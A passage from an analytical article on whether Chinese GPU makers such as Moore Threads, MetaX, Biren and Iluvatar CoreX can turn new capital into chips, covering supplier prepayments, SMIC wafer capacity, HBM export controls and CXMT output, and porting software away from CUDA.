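| Moore Threads | 2.60 | +45% | 3.36 |
| MetaX | 2.20 | +163% | 1.43 |
| Cambricon | 3.04 | +308% | 11.67 |

Three of the four listed GPU makers had about 6.3 billion yuan with suppliers, including Biren's 1.53 billion yuan as of the end of June. That is equal to a fifth of the total the four have raised.

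These sums are very large for companies of this size. In the first quarter of 2026, Moore Threads paid 1.92 billion yuan for goods and services, eight times the 241 million yuan cost of the goods it sold, according to its first-quarter report. This largely explains why its operations have used so much cash in 2026. Moore Threads attributes the purchases to expanding production and strategic stockpiling, 上海证券报 reports.

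MetaX's prepayments and inventory totaled 3.63 billion yuan, enough to last more than three years at the rate it sold goods in the first half of 2026. But MetaX expected third-quarter revenue of 1.2 to 1.8 billion yuan, about as much as in the whole first half, and at that pace the same supplies would last about a year and a half. That is still a long time in a business where a new generation of chips comes out every year or two.

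In its half-year report, MetaX says it orders early and prepays a high proportion of the price because of industry practice, long delivery times and the international situation. It also warns that suppliers may deliver late or not at all, which would tie up its cash and could put the prepaid money at risk. So a deposit buys a better chance of supply, but the designer carries much of the risk if the order doesn't arrive.

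The accounts do not separate wafers from memory and other parts, so we can't tell how much of this money went to foundries. Rivals of the listed GPU makers also have cash to offer. Cambricon had 14.7 billion yuan in prepayments and inventory, compared with 9.6 billion for Moore Threads and MetaX combined. When every designer pays more in advance, none gets ahead of the others in the queue for capacity, and all have less cash left for research.

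### A larger share or more capacity?

The four listed GPU makers have raised about $4.7 billion, enough to buy more than 310,000 advanced wafers at $15,000 each. That is over 15 months of China's entire output by the *Nikkei* estimate, or about five months of SMIC's by SemiAnalysis' figure for 2026. The comparison suggests that wafers are scarcer than money, even though the companies would spend the money on many other things and such a large bid would drive up the price.

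While capacity is fixed, a designer that pays for a larger share takes wafers from someone else. If Moore Threads outbids Cambricon for 1,000 wafers a month, Moore Threads' shareholders benefit, but China gets about the same amount of AI compute. It may get less if the winner's chips are weaker or its yield is lower. Taking wafers from phone chips would add AI compute, but Huawei is unlikely to give up its phone business to help a rival.

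A designer can spend money on improving yield to get more working chips from the same wafers. It can pay engineers to work with the foundry on the causes of defects, add spare compute units so that a die with a fault remains usable, or split a large die in two. Raising yield from 20% to 40% doubles the number of working chips from each wafer. Improving yield is probably the best use of the new money in manufacturing, because it needs nobody's permission and takes nothing from other Chinese designers.

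Customers can also help pay for new lines. In 2021 UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, expanded a plant partly with deposits from customers, who received guaranteed capacity in return. Chinese designers could make similar agreements with SMIC or Hua Hong. If capacity for 10,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres costs $2.5 billion to build, the $4.7 billion that the four companies have raised would pay for capacity for about 19,000 wafers a month. Based on the *Nikkei* estimate, that would roughly double China's output.

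UMC, however, could order whatever machines it wanted. SMIC has for years spent more than $7 billion annually on new plant, considerably more than the four GPU makers have raised in total. In November 2026 it said slow equipment deliveries would affect its capital spending for the year. If SMIC cannot get machines on time with its own money, a deposit from Moore Threads will not speed up delivery.

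### Why new lines take so long

Some of SMIC's equipment orders now take more than 24 months to arrive, according to *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Pan and Baptista, 2026). Long waits partly result from the worldwide boom in chip factories, which affects TSMC and Samsung too. SMIC also can't legally buy much of the best equipment.

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sending chipmaking equipment and parts to Chinese plants that make logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below. The Netherlands and Japan added controls in 2023. Besides EUV scanners, the controls cover the better DUV scanners and many of the machines for coating, etching and inspection, which repeated patterning uses heavily. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* concludes that the controls make it more expensive for China to produce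 chips at the scale that leading AI models need.

Chinese foundries prepared for this by buying equipment early. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, mostly of scanners for older nodes. A foundry can make 7-nanometre chips on some of these machines by adding patterning passes, so part of the planned expansion may come from converting existing lines, which would reduce output of older chips.

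Machines also need maintenance. The US rules cover spare parts and restrict Americans from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese plants. A foundry without a steady supply of parts has to keep larger stocks, find Chinese substitutes, or take parts from one machine to repair another. A shortage can therefore reduce the output of existing lines.

Chinese suppliers are trying to fill the gaps. Huawei has set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, and *Nikkei* reports that JHICC, a Chinese memory company under US sanctions, lets domestic firms test new equipment and materials on a working production line, so that foundries don't have to risk ruining expensive wafers by trying unproven machines themselves. Scanners are the hardest gap to fill. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine but had not yet made a working chip with it. The government was aiming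 for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Skilled staff may be nearly as scarce as machines. A 7-nanometre process has well over a thousand steps, and a foundry gets a good yield only when experienced engineers have adjusted them to work together. Most people in China with that experience work at SMIC. Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked plants can offer them higher salaries, but hiring them away weakens SMIC until it trains replacements, so the country gains less than the new employer.

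Some new capacity is coming. SMIC expects its depreciation expense to rise by about 30% in 2026, and a foundry starts to depreciate a machine when it puts it to use, so SMIC must recently have put a lot of equipment into service. It ordered most of that equipment before the listed GPU makers had sold any shares. A machine ordered in December 2026 with a 24-month wait would arrive in December 2028, and SMIC would then need several more months to install it, test it and raise the yield. A designer that helps pay for a new line today may therefore get few wafers from it before 2029, and by then it will need them for a chip it hasn't designed yet.

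## Can money buy high-bandwidth memory?

A processor die from SMIC also needs memory fast enough to keep it busy. The three foreign companies that make nearly all of the world's HBM need a US licence to sell most of it to Chinese customers.

### Why memory speed matters

For every token (a word or piece of a word), a chip has to read the model's parameters, or weights, from memory. In a mixture-of-experts model it reads only the active weights, the ones that the model uses for that token. For a single user:

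highest tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of active weights

Suppose a model has 80 billion weights of 8 bits each and uses 10 billion of them per token. It takes up 80 gigabytes, but the chip reads only 10 gigabytes for each token. Nvidia's H200, which has HBM, reads 4.8 terabytes per second:

4,800 ÷ 10 = 480 tokens per second

Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 uses GDDR7, the ordinary memory of graphics cards. Epoch AI gives its bandwidth as 1.6 terabytes per second:

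1,600 ÷ 10 = 160 tokens per second

The RTX Pro 6000 can do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Each weight needs two operations per token. At 160 tokens per second, the chip therefore does only 3.2 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its peak, so a faster processor would not help this user.

Data centres waste less by serving many users at once, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. But it also has to read each user's stored conversation separately, and there is more to read as the conversation gets longer. Processing a user's prompt (prefill) takes less reading from memory per token than writing the answer (decode), because the chip can work on all the prompt's tokens together.

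### How manufacturers make HBM

A GDDR chip has 32 data lines, while a stack of HBM3E, the generation in the H200, has 1,024. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives a top speed of 9.6 billion transfers per second on each line:

1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,229 gigabytes per second for each stack

HBM starts as DRAM, the working memory in every computer. The manufacturer etches holes 3 to 5 micrometres wide into the wafer and fills them with metal to make vertical connections. It tests the dies, grinds the wafer down to a few tens of micrometres and cuts it up. It then stacks 8 or 12 good dies on a base die, which carries signals between the stack and the processor. Finally, it tests the stack. A faulty stack that passes can ruin the expensive processor next to it.

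*How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) describes two ways to join the dies in an HBM stack. Samsung and Micron heat and press each die onto the stack in turn. SK Hynix solders the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. This method is faster and removes heat better, and CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is reportedly copying it. But SK Hynix gets its compound from a Japanese supplier under an exclusive deal, and CXMT will probably need years to develop an equally good one with another supplier.

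Losses at each stage multiply. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, assume that 35% of CXMT's dies for HBM3 work and that 70% of its eight-die stacks survive assembly:

0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 25%

A 70% yield for eight-die stacks means about 95.6% of individual bonds succeed. At the same rate, only 58% of twelve-die stacks would work.

If an HBM die measures about 110 square millimetres, about 580 fit on a wafer. CXMT would then get about 18 working eight-die stacks from each wafer. SK Hynix, with a reported overall yield of about 70%, would get about 50.

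### The controls of December 2024

BIS (2024) added HBM to the US export controls on 2 December 2024. The rule covers HBM with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. For a stack of 110 square millimetres, the limit is 220 gigabytes per second, less than a fifth of what HBM3E can reach.

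An exception covers HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, or 363 gigabytes per second for the same stack. That is roughly the level of HBM2, which dates from 2016. BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* limits the exception to exporters that are headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries and have no Chinese parent. They must also ship the memory directly to a packaging plant, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024). The exception is of little use to a Chinese designer that wants to compete with the H200.

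The rule left three other things available:

- **HBM inside a finished accelerator.** Nvidia's H20 came with HBM, for example, and a different set of rules governed its sale. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, report that several Taiwanese companies exploited this by loosely attaching Samsung HBM to very simple processors, so that buyers in China could remove it.
- **Ordinary memory.** This includes GDDR and LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones.
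- **Much of the equipment for making HBM.** CXMT was still not on the Entity List in February 2026, and Japanese and Dutch companies could sell it many machines.

### The foreign stockpile

Chinese companies had months of warning and bought as much HBM as they could. SemiAnalysis estimates that they acquired 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Seven million of these arrived in the month between the rule's announcement and its compliance deadline. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

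In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out by the end of the year. Epoch AI's later model has it running out during 2026. Epoch AI assigns Huawei 80% of the stockpile and estimates that the company entered 2026 with enough HBM for another 280,000 of its 910C chips.

The other 20%, or 2.6 million stacks, would supply about 500,000 accelerators with four stacks each, allowing for losses in packaging. The listed GPU makers had to share those stacks with Baidu, Cambricon and others. Nobody outside these companies knows how many were left.

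Some foreign HBM still reaches China. Wang and colleagues say buyers use offices or partners in third countries, or import partly assembled systems and take out the memory. Popa (2026), summarising a Reuters report in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, says HBM bought through such channels can cost several times the normal price. Grunewald and Akula estimate that HBM makes up half the production cost of an AI chip, so tripling its price would double the cost of making the chip. A chip designer might be able to afford this, but a listed company would also risk US sanctions and could not plan production around such an unreliable supply.

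### Chinese production in late 2026

CXMT missed its target of launching HBM3 in the first half of 2026, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. It now seems to be focusing on HBM3E instead.

| Generation | CXMT's position | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | In production by late 2025 | Too slow for leading accelerators |
| HBM3 | Supply still unstable in June 2026 | Yield of the dies and of stacking |
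| HBM3E | Trial production by September 2026 | The same, with yields of 20% to 30% |
| HBM4 | No known production | The best base dies need an advanced logic process |
| HBM4E | No known production | Probably needs EUV scanners as well |

The HBM3E yield figure comes from two people who spoke to Reuters in October. They said CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese designers, and one of them expected limited production within two months. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. A standard HBM3 stack reaches 819 gigabytes per second, a third less than the best HBM3E. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) reports that production has begun but cites no source.

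Memory makers normally raise their yield before starting production. CXMT decided to start producing HBM3E despite low yields because of the memory shortage in China, according to Hess (2026) in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*. The low yield also raises the cost of each stack (고, 2026, *中CXMT D램 기술 진전···HBM은 삼성·SK와 격차*).

Estimates of China's HBM output in 2026 vary widely.

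| Estimate | Made in | Stacks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Akula | February 2026 | about 7 million |
| SemiAnalysis (CXMT only) | September 2025 | about 2 million |
| Epoch AI (implied by its model) | 2026 | about 1.5 million |

Grunewald and Akula write "dies", but their figure of 600,000 accelerators works only if they mean stacks. Their estimate now looks much too high. In *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, Downing (2026) found in late November that no Chinese company was yet mass-producing HBM.

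Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will supply 240,000 Huawei accelerators with four stacks each. If a fifth of the accelerators fail in packaging, Huawei needs 1.2 million stacks. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and all the HBM from XMC, a smaller producer in Wuhan. This implies that about 350,000 stacks are left for everyone else, enough for fewer than 50,000 accelerators with six stacks each at the same failure rate. Cambricon alone wanted to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

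Supply could grow quickly from this low level. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 a year later. At 18 stacks per wafer, 30,000 wafers would give about 540,000 stacks a month. CXMT is unlikely to reach that by the end of December if it has only just begun limited production, but even half as much would greatly increase the supply in 2027.

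Other Chinese companies are further behind. Reuters reported in September 2025 that YMTC, which makes flash memory for storage, was planning to start making DRAM, including HBM. YMTC already has experience with hybrid bonding, which joins pieces of silicon directly through copper pads. Epoch AI also expects JHICC and Swaysure to have significant HBM capacity by 2030. The packaging company JCET has designed an HBM3E package for a bandwidth of 960 gigabytes per second but cannot make the memory itself. Several equipment makers, including Naura, are developing machines for assembling HBM stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

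### Huawei's own-brand memory

Huawei sells accelerators with own-brand memory but does not say who makes that memory. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor dies. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, and the 950DT has 144 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second.

Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is probably not HBM. In a picture said to show the chip, the memory is too far from the processor to be HBM, and the bandwidth suggests something closer to LPDDR. CXMT was already making plenty of LPDDR when Huawei started volume production in early 2026. The 950DT does need HBM. CXMT is the most likely supplier because no other Chinese company is known to have comparable output, though Huawei may be making some itself with partners.

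### What the listed GPU makers use

MetaX announced the C500 with HBM2E and the C600 with HBM3E. Biren's BR100 had HBM2E, and Iluvatar CoreX's Tiangai 100 had the older HBM2. Moore Threads' S5000 has 80 gigabytes at 1.6 terabytes per second, which is consistent with five 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM2E. But those figures do not prove that it uses HBM2E, since Huawei gets the same speed from what is probably a slower type of memory. There is no reliable information about the memory in the chips that Biren and Iluvatar CoreX sell now.

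The C600 has been shipping since mid-2026, before CXMT planned to start even limited production of HBM3E. Its HBM3E must therefore be foreign, unless MetaX changed the memory after the announcement. MetaX may have bought it before the controls took effect. If so, the C600's output depends on a stockpile that MetaX cannot easily replenish until CXMT or another Chinese supplier can supply HBM3E.

The companies' accounts do not show whether their prepayments have secured any HBM. Reuters reported that MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Huawei and Cambricon raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% in September 2026 as memory costs rose. The designers can evidently pass at least some of the extra cost on to customers, but higher prices do not give them more chips to sell.

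### Can a designer pay CXMT for more?

CXMT has plenty of money, so a large deposit might appeal to it less than to a struggling supplier. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 269 billion yuan, or about 30 billion a month, according to EconoTimes. The listed GPU makers have raised 32 billion yuan, which is about one month of CXMT's revenue.

CXMT also has good commercial reasons to make products other than HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns higher margins. HBM would therefore have to sell for more than three times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue per wafer. CXMT's plan for its share sale did not include an HBM project.

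The government may push CXMT towards HBM anyway, and Wang and colleagues include this in their forecast. But if it does so to strengthen China's AI industry, it will probably want CXMT to supply Huawei first. Alibaba has a different advantage, since it owns nearly 4% of CXMT and buys a lot of ordinary memory from it. Alibaba's chip business, T-Head, is already testing CXMT's HBM3E, as is Cambricon.

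A listed GPU maker can still pay engineers to make its chips work with CXMT's memory, share the cost of testing and promise to buy a fixed amount for several years. This would put it in a better position when production grows in 2027, but would do little for the chips it wants to sell now. Even HBM3E that only performs like HBM3 would be a big improvement for some of these companies. Five such stacks would give about 4.1 terabytes per second, more than two and a half times the S5000's bandwidth.

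### Slower memory

A designer that cannot get HBM can build a chip around another type of memory. The table applies the earlier example, with 10 gigabytes of active weights, to five existing chips.

| Memory | Chip | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Limit for one user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | Nvidia H200 | 4.8 | 480 |
| Huawei's own HBM | Ascend 950DT | 4.0 | 400 |
| HBM2E | Ascend 910C | 3.2 | 320 |
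| GDDR7 | Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | 1.6 | 160 |
| Probably close to LPDDR | Ascend 950PR | 1.6 | 160 |

Huawei's 950PR and 950DT differ only in memory, so comparing them shows how much performance is lost by using the 950PR's substitute for HBM. When memory speed is the limit, it takes two and a half 950PRs to generate as much text as one 950DT. The 950PR loses much less in prefill, the step that processes the prompt. Huawei sells it for that job, so a data centre can use 950PRs for prefill and save the scarce HBM for generating answers.

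SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that GDDR and LPDDR were unsuitable for large-scale inference and for training leading models with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many trial answers. This is largely right for chips that have to handle the whole workload. But Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026, half of its expected output, so it presumably expected customers to have enough uses for them.

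The listed GPU makers could do the same, and Moore Threads already has experience with GDDR from its graphics cards. They would have to redesign the part of the processor that connects to memory, which means another tape-out. They would also need more processor dies to process the same amount of text, and so more wafers from SMIC. Ordinary memory isn't cheap now either. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes shortages across several industries as AI takes up more of the supply. CXMT's average DRAM price rose by about 57% in the first quarter of 2026.

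Customers can use better software to reduce the bandwidth they need. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 doubles the limit on tokens per second, sometimes with a small loss of quality. Nvidia's customers can do this too, so it makes Chinese chips more useful without closing the gap.

### Memory on top of the processor

Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chips hit three walls* that some Chinese companies are trying to avoid HBM by putting DRAM directly on the processor. In an ordinary accelerator, all data enters and leaves through the edges of the processor die. Doubling the die's width and height quadruples its computing area but only doubles its edge length. Hybrid bonding the DRAM to the processor lets connections cover the die's whole surface, so bandwidth can grow as fast as computing power. US controls do not cover most of the bonding machines, and packaging is one of the Chinese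 chip industry's strengths.

The drawback is capacity. If a 110-square-millimetre DRAM die holds 2 to 3 gigabytes, one layer over an 800-square-millimetre processor would hold about 15 to 22, so matching the C600's 144 gigabytes would take at least seven. The processor also heats the memory above it, and hot DRAM has to refresh its data more often. Yields are also a problem, because a faulty memory layer can ruin a good processor. If 40% of processors and 80% of memory layers work, and the manufacturer bonds them before it can sort out the bad ones, only 32% of the pairs will work.

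Zakaria wrote in late 2025 that alternatives of this kind were far from adoption. They may suit small models or the most frequently used data before they can replace HBM. Developing them is still a sensible research project for a designer with several years of funding, since China's HBM shortage may well last longer than it takes to design one chip.

### Is HBM or logic the tighter limit?

SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that HBM limited Chinese AI chip production more than processor dies did. It calculated that in 2026 SMIC could supply enough dies for more than 5 million Huawei 910Cs, while Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. It also pointed out that in trade talks Chinese officials had asked the United States to relax its HBM controls, but had not asked for more access to TSMC or better lithography machines.

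SemiAnalysis's forecast has held up fairly well. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Huawei accelerators with Chinese HBM is close to the predicted range. But SemiAnalysis also said Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects 1.5 million. Huawei got around part of the shortage by designing the 950PR, which does not need HBM and makes up half of that total. Most of the rest use leftover or smuggled foreign HBM.

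Liang and Li emphasise SMIC's capacity instead, but they compare it with design ability rather than memory. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) gives a more technical argument. It found that SMIC's newer N+3 process works for a phone processor, but expects low yields on the much larger dies in data-centre chips. Epoch AI believes Huawei uses N+3 anyway for the smaller dies of the Ascend 950.

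We can check the two positions by estimating how many wafers the main customers need:

- Huawei's 1.5 million Ascends would take about 6,000 to 8,000 wafers a month, at the worst of the defect rates implied by press reports.
- Cambricon's target of 500,000 chips would take about 3,300 at a 20% yield.
- If Huawei sells 40 million phones a year with its own processors, these would take about 10,000, assuming a 70% yield on a die of 137 square millimetres.

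The total is about 20,000 wafers a month. That is all of China's output by the *Nikkei* estimate, but only a third of SMIC's output by SemiAnalysis' figure for 2026.

For China as a whole, HBM still looks like the tighter limit in 2026, even with the lower figure for wafers. China's annual HBM output, about 1.5 million stacks, would be enough for the Ascend 950 dies from roughly 1,000 wafers a month. The government could free up that many wafers by cutting phone production slightly, but it has no similar way to get more HBM quickly.

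The listed GPU makers may be short of both wafers and memory, because Huawei and Cambricon are ahead of them in line for each. A company with a stockpile of old HBM may be waiting mainly for wafers, while one with a good allocation at SMIC may be waiting for memory. In November, an analyst quoted by Yicai said the two things to watch were Chinese foundries' yields and the allocation of HBM.

Nvidia's lead in HBM supply should shrink as CXMT expands. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Chinese designers could respond by putting more processor silicon next to each HBM stack, which would require more wafers from SMIC.

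## Can money free Chinese GPUs from dependence on CUDA?

Customers who have received their accelerators still need to run software that developers mostly wrote for Nvidia's CUDA. Replacing CUDA takes engineers and time but no wafers, HBM or export licences, so the new money should help more with software than with manufacturing.

### What the dependence consists of

CUDA is a programming language with a large set of tools and libraries around it. The table shows Moore Threads' version of each layer.

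| Layer | What it does | Nvidia | Moore Threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Describes work for thousands of threads at once | CUDA C++ | MUSA C++ |
| Compiler | Turns the code into the chip's own instructions | NVCC | MCC |
| Tuned routines | Do common calculations quickly | cuBLAS, cuDNN | muBLAS, muDNN |
| Communication library | Moves data between chips | NCCL | MCCL |
| Framework | Lets developers describe a model in Python | PyTorch | PyTorch with a plug-in |
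| Debugging tools | Find errors and slow steps | Nsight | Its own tools |

The tuned routines consist of kernels, small programs that each do one job on the GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. A developer who works only in PyTorch may never see a kernel, but each PyTorch operation needs at least one that suits the chip.

Some of the Chinese tools are still incomplete. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written kernels on six kinds of chip but could run one of its checks only on Nvidia's, because the others had no equivalent profiling tool. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Moore Threads, left out a comparison with PyTorch's built-in compiler because the company had not yet fully benchmarked the compiler on MUSA.

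Developers' habits are harder to replace than any of these layers. An engineer who has used CUDA for ten years knows its error messages and can find answers to almost any problem online. MetaX cites the difficulty of changing users' habits as one reason its main business has not yet made a profit.

### Moving one kernel to another chip

Softmax is a calculation that every language model uses. At the end of each step, it turns the model's scores for all possible next tokens into probabilities:

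probability of token *i* = e^(score of *i*) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

A CUDA program reserves memory on the GPU with cudaMalloc, copies the scores there with cudaMemcpy, and starts a kernel that gives each row to a group of threads. On a Moore Threads chip, these commands become musaMalloc and musaMemcpy, and the compiler is MCC instead of NVCC. In a PyTorch script, ".cuda()" becomes ".musa()". Moore Threads' conversion tool, Musify, makes most of these changes automatically. Cheng and colleagues used it to convert example kernels, then compiled and tested them, keeping only those that worked.

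A converted kernel can give the right answers and still be slow. Suppose a row has 100,000 scores of 16 bits each, or 200 kilobytes. An H100 can hold the whole row in the fast memory next to its calculating units, so it reads the row from HBM once. A chip with only 64 kilobytes there has to read it twice, once to add up the total and once to divide by it. For 8,000 rows (1.6 gigabytes) and a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second:

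- one read and one write take 2 milliseconds
- two reads and one write take 3 milliseconds

An engineer who knows the chip could split each row among several groups of threads and avoid the second read, but a tool that only replaces names would not make that change.

Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32, and programmers often write that number into their code. On a chip that uses groups of 64, the same code may leave half the threads idle or add up the wrong numbers.

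The losses can be much bigger than in this example. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) describes a kernel that runs on both Nvidia and AMD chips from the same source code. Tuning made it up to 589% faster, so the untuned kernel could take roughly six times as long to do the same work.

### What the four companies have built

Moore Threads gave MUSA nearly the same structure as CUDA under different names, so Musify can do much of its work by substituting names. The company is also adding MUSA support to software that other people maintain. 黄 (2026), in *周苑：摩尔线程MUSA生态开发者数量已突破80万名*, reports that the main version of SGLang, a popular program for running language models, now includes MUSA code. Users no longer need a separate version from Moore Threads. The company has released a free simulator that helps customers plan how to divide training among many chips, and it offers MUSA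 courses on a national education platform.

MetaX stays even closer to CUDA. Its version of PyTorch keeps the device name "cuda", so many scripts run without edits. But its chips have their own instruction set, so they cannot directly run programs compiled for Nvidia. Developers have to recompile them from source with MXMACA, MetaX's platform.

MetaX says MXMACA supports more than 6,000 CUDA applications and 1,000 AI models, including Qwen3.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Although 1,000 is a tiny share of the models available online, most of those are variants of a few designs, so MetaX may well support the models most customers want. The count does not measure how fast the models run.

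MetaX also reports more than 110 million calls to its online programming interfaces between February 2025 and July 2026, or about 208,000 a day. A few automated programs could produce that many, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people use the platform. Its teaching programme may matter more in the long run, since MXMACA is now taught in courses at all nine universities in China's elite C9 group.

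Iluvatar CoreX also compiles CUDA source code and keeps the "cuda" name in PyTorch. Its open-source collection, DeepSpark, contains models that already work on its chips. In February 2025 it announced that it had adapted DeepSeek's R1 in one day, but the first models it put online were small versions of R1 built on Alibaba's Qwen. If Qwen already ran on its chips, there was little left to port.

Biren's BIRENSUPA has its own programming model, compiler and libraries. Customers can use it through a PyTorch plug-in without learning its language, but those who have written their own CUDA kernels must port them.

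Customers can switch easily to a Chinese chip whose software imitates CUDA. But because their code still resembles CUDA code, they can easily return to Nvidia as soon as both governments allow it. The chip maker also has to keep up with whatever Nvidia adds next.

### Do Nvidia's licence terms forbid this?

Nvidia's CUDA licence bars users from reverse engineering the output of its development tools in order to translate it for other companies' chips. The clause drew wide attention in March 2024, when developers found it in the files that come with CUDA.

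The clause most clearly affects tools such as ZLUDA, which translates programs that NVCC has already compiled so that they run on other GPUs. Musify converts source code, which normally belongs to the developer who wrote it. Moore Threads said at the time that the clause did not affect MUSA or Musify. This seems right for a developer's own code, but a program may also contain Nvidia's libraries, and the licence for cuDNN covers only systems with Nvidia GPUs. The Chinese companies therefore have to write their own libraries.

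Nvidia could still argue that copying CUDA's commands infringes its copyright. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that Google's copying of Java's commands for Android was fair use. The ruling helps the Chinese companies' case in the United States, but courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. Nvidia is not publicly known to have sued any of the four. A lawsuit would probably threaten their plans to sell abroad more than their sales in China.

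### Shared languages and tools

Chip makers can also support a programming language that none of them owns. In Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, a programmer describes what to do with a block of data, and the compiler works out what each thread does. Each chip maker has to supply the part of the compiler that produces code for its own chip, but then the same kernel can run on many chips. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, develops FlagOS, open-source software for different AI chips. Much of it is built on Triton, and it includes a library of ready-made kernels, a compiler and a communication library.

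TileLang, which began at Peking University, gives programmers more control over where data sits on the chip. When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, it published TileLang versions of its new kernels alongside the CUDA ones. Huawei and Cambricon announced support for the model the same day. Moore Threads has since released a version of TileLang for MUSA.

Chip makers can also connect at a higher level of software. vLLM, another widely used program for running language models, accepts plug-ins for new hardware, and Huawei and MetaX have each written one. A customer can then switch hardware without changing the commands it uses to run a model.

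A shared programming language does not remove every tie to CUDA. *How well does graph superoptimization transfer?* (2026) describes how researchers used Triton, a shared language, to move Mirage to Huawei's Ascend chips. Mirage is a tool that searches for faster ways to run a model. It could already produce Triton code, but it would not install without CUDA. The researchers had to separate out the parts that required CUDA, update Mirage for newer versions of Triton and add missing operations, including softmax.

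Chinese model developers are making the work easier by giving chip makers early access to new models. When Zhipu released GLM-4.6 in September 2025, the model already ran on chips from Cambricon and Moore Threads. A chip maker that gets a model only on release day starts behind Nvidia, and by the time the chip maker catches up, customers may have moved on to the next model.

### Why inference is easier to move

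A company that buys chips for inference needs a limited set of kernels for the models it offers. It can compare the new chip's outputs with the old one's and move one service at a time. Its users send requests over the internet and don't need to know which chip runs them.

Training needs a second set of kernels to calculate changes to the model's weights, and fast communication among all the chips. Small numerical errors can build up over weeks and ruin the model. Researchers also keep changing the model's design, so they have to use new kernels before anyone has had time to tune them.

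*Meganeura* (2026) gives a rough idea of the difference. It describes software that runs on GPUs from several makers through common graphics interfaces, and scores how close that software came to the best time on each machine, with 1 as the top score. The software scored 0.75 in ordinary inference, compared with 0.81 for the chip makers' own software, and 0.52 in training, compared with 0.93. Without one invalid result, its training score would have been 0.62, which is still far behind. The tests did not cover Chinese AI chips, so only the general pattern is relevant here.

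With enough work, a Chinese company can make an important inference kernel very efficient. Huawei reported in 2025 that its attention kernel for DeepSeek's models reached about 65% of an Ascend chip's peak calculating speed and 84% of its memory bandwidth, compared with about 67% and 90% for DeepSeek's kernel on Nvidia's H800. The listed GPU makers have far fewer engineers than Huawei, but they need to tune only a few such kernels to run a popular model well.

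Training has been harder. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips and could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference.

Moore Threads has better evidence for its own chips. Cheng and colleagues trained MusaCoder, an AI model that writes kernels, on 512 S5000s. The training included reinforcement learning, in which the cluster had to generate code, test it and update the model, so it used much more of the software than a simple benchmark does. But they started from Alibaba's Qwen models, and Moore Threads' engineers were there to fix problems.

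### Can AI write the missing kernels?

AI systems can already write many kernels for Chinese chips, though how well they do depends heavily on the chip and the test.

Zang and colleagues, most of them at BAAI, asked AI systems to write Triton versions of 110 PyTorch operations for chips from Nvidia, Moore Threads, Iluvatar CoreX, Hygon and two unnamed makers. They chose 50 of the most common operations and 60 rarer ones. An AI system had 30 minutes for each operation, and its version had to give correct results for every combination of settings tested.

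Cheng and colleagues used a MUSA version of KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks ranging from single operations to whole models. Each AI model made eight attempts per task. MusaCoder was specially trained for this work, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a general model.

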